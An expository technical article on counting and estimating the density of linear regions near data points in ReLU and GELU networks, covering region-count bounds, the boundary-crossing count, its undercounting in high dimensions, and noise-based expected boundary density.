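# Local density of linear regions around data as a diagnostic of training and robustness

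## How a ReLU network divides its input space

Each unit in a ReLU neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network divides its input space, the set of all inputs it could receive, into regions. Within each region, the output is an affine function of the input, meaning a fixed linear map plus a fixed constant. Since about 2014, theorists have counted these regions to gauge how complicated a function a network can represent. More recent work instead measures how densely the borders between regions lie around data points, a quantity usually called local complexity.

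The local measure drew attention because of its behaviour over long training runs. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) reported that the borders near the data become sparser late in training, and that classifiers begin to withstand adversarial attacks at about the same time. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cause for this finding. If the two changes are linked, a count of nearby borders might provide information about a network's robustness or training progress that ordinary accuracy does not.

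An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) mentions an image of a barn that a network labels "pig" after the attacker adds a nearly undetectable signal. Experimenters mostly search for such inputs with projected gradient descent (PGD) or AutoAttack. PGD changes the input in small repeated steps, each in a direction that raises the classifier's error, and keeps the result within a fixed distance ε of the original. AutoAttack runs several different attacks and is the stricter test.

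Memorization means that a network fits its training examples one by one without learning a rule that carries over to new ones. Experimenters induce it by assigning labels at random, so that there is no rule to learn. Grokking is a rise in accuracy on unseen test examples long after accuracy on the training examples has reached its maximum. Balestriero and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any desirable property that appears well after the training error has almost vanished, including robustness to attack. When that property is robustness, the narrower term is delayed robustness.

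### Neurons, activation patterns and regions

A neuron takes a vector of inputs $\mathbf{x}$, multiplies it by a vector of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and adds a bias $\beta$ to get its pre-activation, $z = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta$. The activation function ReLU (for "rectified linear unit") then turns $z$ into $\max(0, z)$, which the neuron passes to the next layer. The inputs at which $z = 0$ make up the neuron's boundary. For a neuron in the first layer, this boundary is a hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. The neuron outputs zero on one side of the hyperplane, and on the other side its output grows in proportion to the distance from the hyperplane.

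Suppose one writes down, for a given input, whether the pre-activation of each neuron is positive or negative. This list is the input's activation pattern, and as long as it stays the same nothing nonlinear is left in the network. A neuron with a positive pre-activation passes it on unchanged, and a neuron with a negative one passes on zero, so each ReLU amounts to multiplication by 1 or by 0. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, express this with a diagonal matrix $D$ for each layer, with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. For a network with one hidden layer, weight matrices $W_1, W_2$ and bias vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \mathbf{b}_2$, the output is

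$$f(\mathbf{x}) = W_2 D\,(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{b}_2 = A\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}, \qquad A = W_2 D W_1,\quad \mathbf{b} = W_2 D\,\mathbf{b}_1 + \mathbf{b}_2 .$$

Each additional layer adds another weight matrix and another $D$. $A$ and $\mathbf{b}$ depend on the input only through its pattern, so inputs with the same pattern share one affine function, which generally differs from those of other patterns.

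A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function. The term also often refers to the set of inputs that share an activation pattern. Such a set is convex because it is defined by one linear inequality per neuron. ReLU is continuous, so the network is too, and the affine functions of two neighbouring regions agree along their common border.

### A small network

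A network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, is enough to see all of this. Let its first layer have three neurons with the pre-activations

$$z_1 = x - y - 0.45, \qquad z_2 = x + y - 1, \qquad z_3 = y - 0.45,$$

and let a single second-layer neuron combine their outputs with weights $(1, -1, 1)$ and bias 0.3. Its pre-activation is

$$s = \max(0, z_1) - \max(0, z_2) + \max(0, z_3) + 0.3 .$$

At the input (0.9, 0.2), the first two pre-activations are positive and the third is negative. The third term is therefore zero, and $s = (x - y - 0.45) - (x + y - 1) + 0.3 = -2y + 0.85$, so $A = (0, -2)$ and $b = 0.85$ on this region. The same calculation gives $A$ and $b$ for the other patterns.

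| Signs of $z_1, z_2, z_3$ | An input in the region | $s$ on the region |
|---|---|---|
| − − − | (0.2, 0.2) | $0.3$ |
| + − − | (0.7, 0.1) | $x - y - 0.15$ |
| − + − | (0.7, 0.4) | $-x - y + 1.3$ |
| − − + | (0.2, 0.6) | $y - 0.15$ |
| + + − | (0.9, 0.2) | $-2y + 0.85$ |
| − + + | (0.6, 0.8) | $-x + 0.85$ |
| + + + | (1.1, 0.6) | $-y + 0.4$ |

Three signs allow eight combinations, but the table has seven rows because + − + never occurs. For every input, $z_2 = z_1 + 2z_3 + 0.35$, so $z_2$ is positive whenever $z_1$ and $z_3$ are both positive. Geometrically, the three lines enclose a small triangle, which is the region − + −, and an input with the missing pattern would have to lie on the far side of all three of the triangle's edges at once.

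Suppose the sign of $s$ decides between two classes. The predicted class then changes at the decision boundary, where $s = 0$. This boundary runs through three of the seven regions, including the triangle, so two inputs can share a linear region and still belong to different classes. For example, (0.7, 0.4) and (0.88, 0.44) both lie in the triangle, but $s$ is 0.2 at the first and −0.02 at the second.

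If the second-layer neuron also applies its ReLU, it splits each of those three regions in two, along a boundary that bends where it meets the first-layer lines. This gives ten activation patterns. The final output is zero on four of the ten regions, and these adjoin one another, so they count as one affine piece. There are therefore seven distinct affine pieces again, but not the same seven as in the table.

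Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use, and they give a network for which the six counts are 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3. The count of activation patterns is never smaller than any of the others. According to Hanin and Rolnick (2019), the difference is seldom large for generic weights. They prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that most regions with different patterns also have different gradients.

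### The largest possible number of regions

The seven regions of the small network are an instance of a general formula. Start with an empty plane, which is one region, and add lines one at a time, with no two parallel and no three through a common point. The first line makes two regions. The second crosses the first, which divides it into two pieces, and each piece splits one existing region, for a total of four. The third line crosses both earlier lines, has three pieces, and adds three regions. The same bookkeeping works for $n$ hyperplanes in $d$ dimensions, where the earlier hyperplanes cut each new one into as many pieces as they would make regions in $d-1$ dimensions. The total is

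$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i},$$

which for three lines in the plane is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this result from Zaslavsky's work of 1975 and note that it is an upper limit, which an arrangement reaches exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position. If $n$ is no larger than $d$, the sum equals $2^n$ and every sign pattern occurs. If $n$ is much larger than $d$, the sum is close to $n^d/d!$.

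For one hidden layer that settles the matter. With more layers the maximum is far higher, and the construction by which Montúfar and colleagues show this is a kind of folding. They take a group of $p$ neurons that all respond to the same input coordinate and add their outputs with alternating signs. The sum is a zigzag that maps $p$ neighbouring intervals onto the single interval from 0 to 1. Whatever the next layer does on that interval then appears $p$ times over in the original input, and the next layer can fold again. For a network with $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, each at least $d$, they obtain a maximum of at least

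$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_i}{d} \right\rfloor^{d}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n_L}{j} .$$

At fixed width, each extra layer multiplies the bound by the same factor, so the bound grows exponentially with depth. With two inputs and 96 neurons, a single-layer network can have at most 4,657 regions, while a network with three layers of 32 neurons can have at least 34,668,544 if its weights are suitable.

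The advantage of depth depends on the number of inputs, though. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, tightened the bounds and concluded that a deep network can have more regions than every one-layer network of equal size only if its neurons outnumber its input dimensions. Otherwise, a single layer can already produce every activation pattern, so adding depth cannot increase the maximum number of regions.

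### The number to expect

The maximum number of regions over all possible weights need not describe any trained network, and a network whose weights and biases are all zero has exactly one region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, ask where ordinary networks fall between these extremes. They first note that constructions with very many regions are fragile. For example, a known design produces a sawtooth function with $2^n$ teeth from $3n + 4$ neurons, but adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases destroys most of the pattern.

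They then prove that for random weights and biases, the expected number of regions along a line segment is proportional to its length times the number of neurons, with no exponential dependence on depth. Intuitively, a neuron adds a border on the line only where its pre-activation passes through zero. If the pre-activation changes at a moderate rate and the bias is random, this happens only a few times per unit of length, whichever layer the neuron is in.

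Hanin and Rolnick's paper on activation patterns carries the argument over to volumes. For $N$ neurons and $d$ inputs, with $N$ at least $d$, the expected number of regions per unit volume in a sufficiently large cube is at most

$$\frac{(T N)^{d}}{d!},$$

where the constant $T$ depends on how steep the neurons' pre-activations are and how tightly the biases cluster. This is the large-$n$ form of the one-layer formula, up to that constant. On average, depth buys almost nothing. The theorem has a gap where image data are concerned, because with fewer neurons than inputs the bound is only $2^N$, which is no restriction at all. Nor is there any guarantee that $T$ stays bounded while a network trains.

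The evidence about what happens during training is therefore experimental. The same paper describes a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons. Folding could give this architecture more than 34 million regions, but at random initialization it has about 4,600. Hanin and Rolnick trained the network for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to reproduce random labels on random points, a task on which more regions ought to help. The count rose, and rose more when there was more to memorize, but it stayed within a small constant factor of its initial value. They also trained a network of the same size on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with varying shares of the labels replaced by random ones. The number of regions along lines through the input space stayed close to 96, the number of neurons, and was slightly higher when more of the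 labels were random.

A global count of linear regions mostly reflects how many neurons a network has, and it barely differs between a network that has learned to recognize digits and one that has memorized noise. Computing it exactly is also intractable in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

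The total number of regions stops being informative when the data is high-dimensional. By the formula above, a first layer of 32 neurons acting on 784 pixels produces $2^{32}$ regions, more than four billion, for any weights that put the hyperplanes in general position. Training could therefore move every hyperplane without changing the total. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so hardly any of the regions contain one.

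Training can greatly change where the borders lie relative to the data. Hanin and Rolnick described the local density of regions as a convenient proxy for how complex or smooth a network is in a given place. This density varies a lot even within the small network, which has seven regions in total. All three of its first-layer lines pass within 0.11 of the point (0.7, 0.4), but none passes within 0.3 of (0.1, 0.1).

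## Counting neuron boundaries near a data point

The distance from a data point $\mathbf{x}$ to a first-layer neuron's boundary is $|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta|\,/\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$, where $\mathbf{w}$ and $\beta$ are the neuron's weights and bias. Boundaries in later layers bend, and no comparable formula gives their distance. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) instead place a small set of points around an input and count the neurons whose pre-activation is positive at some of these points and negative at others. This boundary-crossing count does not depend on labels or the loss function, so one can compute it around training images, test images or random points.

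### The procedure

To compute the count at an input $\mathbf{x}$ with $D$ coordinates:

1. Choose a radius $r$ and a number of directions $P$, and draw $P$ random directions $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_P$, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another.
2. Form the $2P$ points $\mathbf{x} + r\mathbf{v}_p$ and $\mathbf{x} - r\mathbf{v}_p$. They are the corners of a cross-polytope, which is a diamond for $P = 2$ and an octahedron for $P = 3$.
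3. Pass all $2P$ points through the network and record every neuron's pre-activation at each of them.
4. In each layer, count the neurons whose pre-activation does not have the same sign at all the points.
5. Add the counts of all layers.

The neighbourhood is the convex hull of the $2P$ points, the smallest convex set that contains them. Humayun and colleagues usually repeat the procedure for 1,024 training, 1,024 test and 1,024 random points, and plot the average for each group. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, the published code (*local_complexity.py*) treats each filter at each position as a separate neuron.

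### The rule for the first layer

For a first-layer neuron, the outcome of the sign test is easy to predict. Write $z = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta$ for its pre-activation at the centre. At the point $\mathbf{x} \pm r\mathbf{v}_p$ the pre-activation is $z \pm r\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_p$. Over all the points, the largest value is therefore $z + r\max_p|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_p|$ and the smallest is $z - r\max_p|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_p|$. These two have opposite signs, and the neuron adds 1 to the count, exactly when

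$$|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta| \;<\; r\,\max_{p}|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_p| .$$

Dividing both sides by $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$ turns the left side into the distance from $\mathbf{x}$ to the boundary, and the right side into $r$ times the largest absolute cosine between $\mathbf{w}$ and any of the directions. That cosine is at most 1, so every first-layer boundary counted passes within $r$ of the data point.

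In high dimensions, the procedure can miss neuron boundaries that pass well inside the ball. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, and the angle between a random direction in that space and any given weight vector typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{784} \approx 0.036$. The largest of 25 such cosines is usually near 0.08. With $r = 0.005$, the procedure then counts a first-layer neuron only if its boundary passes within roughly 0.0004 of the image. It will almost never count a neuron whose boundary is 0.002 away, although that boundary is well within the ball's radius of 0.005.

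The size of a neuron's weights does not affect its own sign test, since multiplying $\mathbf{w}$ and $\beta$ by a constant $c > 0$ multiplies both sides of the inequality by $c$. The same holds in any layer, because $cz$ and $z$ have the same sign at every point. However, this scaling also multiplies the neuron's output by $c$, which can change the signs of neurons in later layers. Dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by $c$ prevents this and keeps both the entire count and the network's function unchanged.

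### A worked count

Take the small network of the previous section at the input (1, 0.5), with $r = 0.1$ and the two coordinate axes as directions. The four points and their pre-activations are:

| Point | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | −0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| (1, 0.6) | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| (1, 0.4) | 0.15 | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

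The first and third columns of pre-activations and the column for the second-layer neuron contain both signs, so the total is 3. The first-layer count agrees with the rule because, at the centre, $z_1$ and $z_3$ are both 0.05, which is less than $0.1 \times 1$, while $z_2$ is 0.5, which is greater.

The first-layer rule fails for the second-layer neuron. At (1, 0.5) its pre-activation is $s = -y + 0.4$. If that formula held throughout the neighbourhood, $s$ would reach zero at the lowest point and never become positive. But the lowest point lies beyond the third neuron's boundary, where $s = -2y + 0.85$, so $s$ is positive there and changes sign within the neighbourhood.

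In the same example, rescaling the first neuron by halving its weights and bias leaves the signs of $z_1$ unchanged but lowers $s$ at (1, 0.4) from 0.05 to −0.025. All four values of $s$ are then negative, so the total falls to 2. Doubling the second layer's weight on that neuron's output brings the total back to 3.

### Undercounting in later layers

Different random directions can give different counts. If the only direction in the example is the horizontal axis, then $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is zero for the third neuron, so it is not counted at any radius. Only the first neuron is counted, and the total is 1. Adding directions can only make a neuron more likely to be counted, but the gain shrinks quickly. In 784 dimensions, going from 25 directions to 100 raises the typical largest cosine from about 0.08 to about 0.10, and using all 784 directions would raise it to only about 0.12.

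Beyond the first layer, the count can also miss boundaries because the method is approximate. Humayun and colleagues describe it as approximating the neighbourhood's image in each layer by the hull of the propagated corner points. In the small network at (0.7, 0.4), with $r = 0.3$ and the coordinate axes as directions, the count includes all three first-layer neurons but not the second-layer neuron, because $s$ is positive at all four corners (0.05, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.45). Yet $s$ is −0.02 at (0.88, 0.44), which is inside the diamond. The area where $s$ is negative enters the diamond through an edge, between two corners, and the sign test checks only the corners.

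The first layer sends the four corners to (0.15, 0.4, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0.4, 0.25) and (0.15, 0, 0), and the input (0.88, 0.44) to (0, 0.32, 0). No weighted average of the four corner images gives (0, 0.32, 0), so part of the neighbourhood's true image lies outside their hull.

This error can only make the count too low, so the count is a lower bound on the true number. If a neuron's pre-activation is negative at one corner and positive at another, it must be zero somewhere on the straight line between them, because the network is continuous. That line lies inside the neighbourhood, so every counted neuron has a boundary that crosses the neighbourhood. In practice, the question is how far the count falls below the true number.

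A small radius makes the count more reliable because earlier layers are less likely to fold the neighbourhood. Where no earlier boundary crosses it, the preceding layers together act as a single affine map, which carries the hull of the corners exactly onto the hull of their images.

### Boundaries and regions

Humayun and colleagues use the number of boundaries in a neighbourhood as a proxy for the number of regions, which also depends on how the boundaries cross each other. If $M$ distinct hyperplanes all pass through the interior of a neighbourhood, they divide it into at least $M + 1$ regions, and exactly $M + 1$ if no two of them meet inside it. The upper limit is the sum of binomial coefficients from the previous section, which *Exact signal recovery from generative priors with sigmoid output activation* (2026) uses to bound the complexity of networks with piecewise-linear activations.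 For example, ten hyperplanes can divide a 25-dimensional neighbourhood into as few as 11 regions or as many as 1,024.

The small network provides an example of each kind. At (1, 0.5) with $r = 0.1$, the count is 3, and the three boundaries do not meet inside the diamond, so they cut it into four regions. At (0.7, 0.4) with $r = 0.3$, the count is also 3, but the three lines cross one another inside the diamond and cut it into seven regions. The count also missed a second-layer boundary there, which adds more regions.

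The count also doesn't reflect how much the function changes at a boundary. A barely noticeable bend adds as much to the count as a sharp one. Multiplying the weights of a network's final linear output by ten makes the function ten times as steep everywhere but doesn't change any pre-activation in the hidden layers, so the count stays the same. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) raises this objection against region density in general, using experiments that compare it with a more direct measure of nonlinearity. As the networks in these experiments grew through the range in which test error rises and then falls again, nearby linear regions became more similar, and nonlinearity and harmful overfitting declined together. The paper concludes that estimates that give every region equal weight are fragile for large trained networks.

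Some of the boundaries do not affect the output. Suppose the small network's final output is the value of its second-layer neuron after the ReLU. Near (1, 0.5), the output is then zero on three of the four regions, and the function bends only along the line $y = 0.425$. The output is zero on both sides of the other two boundaries in the count of 3. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, exclude such boundaries from their measure by requiring a path of active neurons from the neuron that creates the boundary to the output.

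The function can also bend where no pre-activation changes sign. Many image classifiers contain max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small block. Such a layer switches from one affine function to another when a different entry becomes the largest. *Exact signal recovery from generative priors with sigmoid output activation* points out that these switches also happen along hyperplanes. A test of pre-activation signs does not detect them.

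### Smooth activation functions

Transformers often use GELU in place of ReLU. GELU multiplies the pre-activation $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than $z$. It is close to ReLU for large positive and negative $z$, but it has no corner at zero, so a network built from it has no linear regions in the strict sense. Humayun and colleagues still compute the count for such networks, including a transformer that learns modular addition and a GPT-style model of Shakespeare's text, and find that it changes over training in much the same way as with ReLU.

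In a GELU network, a sign change still shows that the pre-activation passes through zero somewhere in the neighbourhood. GELU curves most strongly at zero, so a count that falls over time could mean that the data points are moving from the curved part into the nearly straight parts on either side.

In a GELU network, a sign change does not mean that the network switches from one affine function to another, and it is a poor guide to how much the slope changes. Between $z = -0.01$ and $z = 0.01$, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, whereas the slope of a GELU rises only from about 0.492 to 0.508. The GELU's slope changes much more between $z = 0.5$ and $z = 1$, from about 0.87 to 1.08, even though $z$ stays positive.

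For a GELU neuron, the scale of the weights also matters. Multiplying the weights and bias by a large constant squeezes the neuron's curved part into a thinner layer around the boundary, so the neuron behaves more like a ReLU. This rescaling doesn't change the result of the sign test.

Fahradyan and colleagues justify applying the linear-region picture to smooth activations by noting that piecewise affine functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. But an accurate approximation of GELU needs several pieces, and their corners need not lie where the pre-activation is zero. The approximation theorem therefore does not establish that counting zeros measures the density of those corners.

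### Checks against known answers

Counting the regions in a high-dimensional neighbourhood exactly is intractable, so Humayun and colleagues tested their method mostly on cases where they knew what result to expect.

The first test used a linear network with 50 layers of width 400, random weights and zero biases. Without biases, every neuron's boundary passes through the origin of its layer's input space, so the correct count at the origin is the total number of neurons. The method found all of them for every radius from 0.0001 to 10, even with only two directions. This is some evidence that the code works, but the test could hardly have failed. At the origin, the left side of the first-layer rule is zero and the right side is positive, whatever the radius. A linear network also keeps each pair of opposite corners exactly opposite in every later layer, so the same reasoning applies there.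 Folding, which makes the approximation inexact, never occurs in a linear network.

In the second test, they moved the neighbourhood away from the origin through the input space of a random network with 18 layers of width 100. The network used leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope in place of ReLU's flat part. Hanin and Rolnick's theory predicts a lower density of regions further out, and the count did fall. The count also rose with the number of directions $P$ but levelled off, so Humayun and colleagues conclude that a modest number of directions is enough. They varied $P$ at a fixed radius of 5, a thousand times the radius they generally use around data. Still, the largest cosine grows slowly in 784 dimensions, which is a reason to expect a similar levelling off at small radii, at least in the first layer.

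In the test closest to actual use, Humayun and colleagues trained a network with three layers of width 200 on MNIST for 100,000 steps and saved 20 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they computed the boundary-crossing count around 500 training images with $P = 25$ and $r = 0.001$, and compared it with the number of regions found by SplineCam, which computes regions exactly on two-dimensional slices. The two measures rose and fell similarly over training. This supports using the count to track one network during training. It does not establish that the count ranks individual images correctly, and the network is far smaller than those the method has since been applied to.

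A fourth comparison shows the effect of the radius. For a network with two inputs, Humayun and colleagues computed the count at each point of a 300 × 300 grid and compared the resulting image with the exact boundaries. On a domain 20 units wide, the count traces individual boundaries at a radius of 0.05, but at larger radii, up to 1, it gives a blurred map of where boundaries are common.

They also measured how strongly a network's layers deform the neighbourhood. They treated the $2P$ corner points as a graph in which each point is connected to every other point except its opposite, and tracked the average eccentricity of the points from layer to layer. A point's eccentricity is the length of the shortest path to the point furthest from it. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and averaged over the neighbourhoods of 1,000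 training images. The deformation stayed low for radii up to about 0.014, but grew almost exponentially with depth for large radii.

The measurement was repeated on ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network whose shortcut connections carry a layer's input past the next few layers. This network shrank the neighbourhoods, and the deformation was again lower for radii up to 0.014.

Eccentricity is only an indirect sign that the hull approximation is poor, because an affine map can greatly stretch a neighbourhood, and so raise its eccentricity, without making the approximation worse. A direct test would look for boundaries that cross the neighbourhood without separating any of its corners, for instance by adding many random interior points and measuring how much the count rises.

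The method is fast enough to run repeatedly while a network trains. For a ResNet18 that Humayun and colleagues trained on the full ImageNet dataset, counting boundaries around 1,000 test images took about 28 seconds on one RTX 8000 graphics card. The method computes no gradients and needs one forward pass per corner point, which is 50 passes per image when $P = 25$.

### Settings, and which counts one can compare

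Humayun and colleagues usually set $P = 25$ and $r = 0.005$, but they reduce the radius to 0.0001 for ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fahradyan and colleagues use 0.005 for most networks and 0.001 for ResNets, with 12 directions, which they say follows the earlier choice. The code may explain the mismatch. Its argument `n` is the number of points, not directions, and the function halves it and rounds down, so entering 25 gives 12 directions and 24 points. In 784 dimensions, using 12 directions instead of 25 would lower the typical largest cosine from about 0.08 to about 0.07, a small difference but enough to shift the counts.

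Some other details of the code matter when reproducing a curve. The code draws one set of directions per call and uses it for all the inputs in that call, so an unusual draw affects the whole average. Using the same directions at every checkpoint requires fixing the random seed. The code processes inputs in batches of 32 by default. If the number of inputs is not a multiple of the batch size, it prints a warning, skips the incomplete last batch and leaves zeros in the results, which lower the average unless they are removed. For networks with shortcut connections, it can add the outputs of several layers before the sign test, which is necessary where a ReLU acts on the sum of a layer's output and a shortcut.

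The raw counts vary widely between networks. With the same radius and number of directions, Fahradyan and colleagues obtain about 12 for their small GPT on Shakespeare's text, about 48 for ViT Tiny, a small transformer for images, and about 2,483 for Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. These counts don't show that Pythia computes a function 200 times as complicated near its data as the small GPT does, partly because a larger network has more neurons that could change sign. The code also returns the share of each layer's neurons that change sign, which corrects for network size but still depends on the input space. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, about four times as many as MNIST images, so the typical cosines are half as large and a given radius reaches only half as far towards the first-layer boundaries.

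The count also depends on the units of the input. Multiplying all pixel values by ten and dividing the first-layer weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. It also leaves the left side of the first-layer rule unchanged but makes the right side ten times smaller, so fewer neurons satisfy the rule.

Counts at different radii are not comparable either. For the small network at (1, 0.5), the count is 0 at a radius of 0.04, 3 at 0.1 and 4 at 0.6. Comparing checkpoints of one network avoids most of these difficulties if the inputs, directions and radius stay fixed. Even then, the choice of radius can affect the shape of the curve. Humayun and colleagues mostly found similar curves at small and large radii, but for the shallowest of their MNIST networks, the late fall in the count appeared only at a larger radius.

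## Other ways to measure region density near data

The boundary-crossing count depends on a radius and a random set of directions, and it weights every neuron that changes sign equally. Other measures replace the radius with noise on the biases, use paths instead of balls, or weight each boundary by how much the function's slope changes there. For the same network, their results can conflict with the count and with one another.

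### Expected boundary density

For a fixed network, boundary density at a point can't be usefully defined by taking the amount of neuron boundary in a ball around the point, dividing by the ball's volume, and letting the ball shrink. The limit is zero at any point off the boundaries, because a small enough ball contains none of them, and infinite at any point on a boundary.

Patel and Montúfar get around this by adding independent Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, to every bias. The noise shifts the boundaries, and the average over many draws spreads each of them into a smooth band. With $d$ inputs, the density at $\mathbf{x}$ is

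$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}_d(B_\epsilon(\mathbf{x}))}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{vol}_{d-1}(\mathcal{B}\cap B_\epsilon(\mathbf{x}))\big],$$

where $B_\epsilon(\mathbf{x})$ is the ball of radius $\epsilon$ and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of inputs at which the slope of the noisy network jumps. For two inputs this is boundary length per unit area, and for one input it is the number of breakpoints per unit length. The expected boundary density of the whole network is the average of $f$ over the data distribution. Patel and Montúfar leave the weights alone because noise on the weights would tilt the boundaries as well as move them, but they tried both kinds of noise on a network with two inputs and the resulting maps looked similar.

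Their Theorem 2 turns the definition into something one can compute. With the bias counted as part of the pre-activation, the expected boundary density is

$$\sum_{i}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\lVert\nabla z_i(\mathbf{x})\rVert\;\rho_\sigma(z_i(\mathbf{x}))\;\mathbb{1}_i(\mathbf{x})\Big].$$

The sum is over all neurons, and the expectation is over data points and noise. Here $z_i$ is the pre-activation of neuron $i$, computed with noise in the earlier layers but not in the neuron's own bias.

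The factor $\rho_\sigma(z_i(\mathbf{x}))$ is the density of the Gaussian noise at the pre-activation. The noise puts the neuron's boundary on $\mathbf{x}$ if it cancels the pre-activation. This is likely when $z_i(\mathbf{x})$ is small compared with $\sigma$ and very unlikely when it is several times larger than $\sigma$.

The gradient norm $\lVert\nabla z_i(\mathbf{x})\rVert$ converts units of pre-activation to distance in the input space. For a one-dimensional input, the boundary is within $\epsilon$ of $x$ when the noise falls in an interval of width $2\epsilon\,|z_i'(x)|$, so doubling the neuron's slope doubles the width of the interval.

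The last factor is 1 if a path of active neurons leads from neuron $i$ to the output, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has one neuron in each of two hidden layers. At the first neuron's breakpoint its output is zero, so the second neuron's pre-activation equals its bias. The breakpoint shows in the output only if that bias is positive, which happens in half of the draws if its mean is zero. In wide networks the factor hardly matters, because a fully connected layer blocks every path only when all of its neurons are off. Patel and Montúfar found no blocked neurons at any stage of training in the wider of two four-layer networks they trained on MNIST.

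For the small network of the first section, with $s$ as its output and $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula gives about 8.8 at the point (0.7, 0.4), which is close to all three lines, and about 0.009 at (0.1, 0.1). At (0.7, 0.4) the third neuron contributes 3.5 and the second 3.4. The second neuron's line is further away (0.071 against 0.05), but its steeper gradient nearly makes up the difference.

### Dependence on the scale of the weights

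For a single neuron with $z = 2x$, a mean bias of 0 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, Theorem 2 gives $f(x) = 2\rho_{0.5}(2x)$, which is about 1.60 at $x = 0$ and 0.22 at $x = 0.5$.

Halving the neuron's weight, so that $z = x$, and doubling the weight on its output does not change the function the network computes without noise, and the breakpoint stays at zero. But noise of a given size now moves the breakpoint twice as far, so the density at 0 halves to 0.80 and the density at 0.5 rises from 0.22 to 0.48. The boundary-crossing count would not change.

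The same calculation works for any first-layer neuron with weight vector $\mathbf{w}$. If its boundary is at distance $t$ from the data point, the neuron contributes the density at $t$ of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$. This standard deviation acts like the radius $r$ in the boundary-crossing count, but it varies between neurons and is larger for those with smaller weights. Any boundary much closer than $\sigma/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$ contributes roughly $0.4\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert/\sigma$.

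If the density falls during training, the boundaries may have moved away from the data, or the weights may have shrunk while the boundaries stayed where they were. Telling which requires checking the weight norms. Patel and Montúfar would not necessarily consider this dependence on weight scale a defect. They want a measure that is stable under small parameter changes, and they argue that an average over nearby parameter settings can be more meaningful than a count at one setting. Still, the expected boundary density depends on the parameters and not just on the function.

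In exchange, the measure detects nearby boundaries that the boundary-crossing count misses in high dimensions. Theorem 2 uses each neuron's gradient, which points straight at that neuron's boundary, so how far the theorem reaches does not depend on the number of dimensions.

An estimate takes more computation than the count because it needs the gradient of every neuron with respect to the input, at every data point and for every draw of the noise. The count needs only forward passes. Patel and Montúfar drop the path factor in practice, so they estimate an upper bound. The experimenter chooses $\sigma$. Patel and Montúfar use 0.05 to map a network that reproduces a picture of a rabbit, and show the same map at 0.025 and 0.1.

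They also plotted the sum of the gradient norms alone, and the map still resembled the original pattern of regions. This gives some support to the bounds they derive from gradient norms. It also suggests that much of what the measure captures in deeper layers is steepness, since the sum doesn't include the distance to any boundary.

### An upper bound for a ball

The boundary-crossing count is a lower bound on the number of linear regions. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, compute an upper bound. Their algorithm finds, layer by layer, which neurons could change sign inside a ball of radius $r$ around a data point.

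A first-layer pre-activation changes by at most $r\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$ within the ball. The neuron can therefore change sign only if its boundary is no further than $r$ from the centre, and no random directions are involved. For a neuron in a later layer, the algorithm sorts its inputs into two groups:

- Some inputs are a single affine function throughout the ball. The algorithm adds these up, with their weights, into one affine function with gradient $\mathbf{g}$, which changes by at most $r\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert$.
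- The other inputs may bend somewhere in the ball. For each of these it takes the largest change the input could undergo and multiplies it by the absolute value of the weight.

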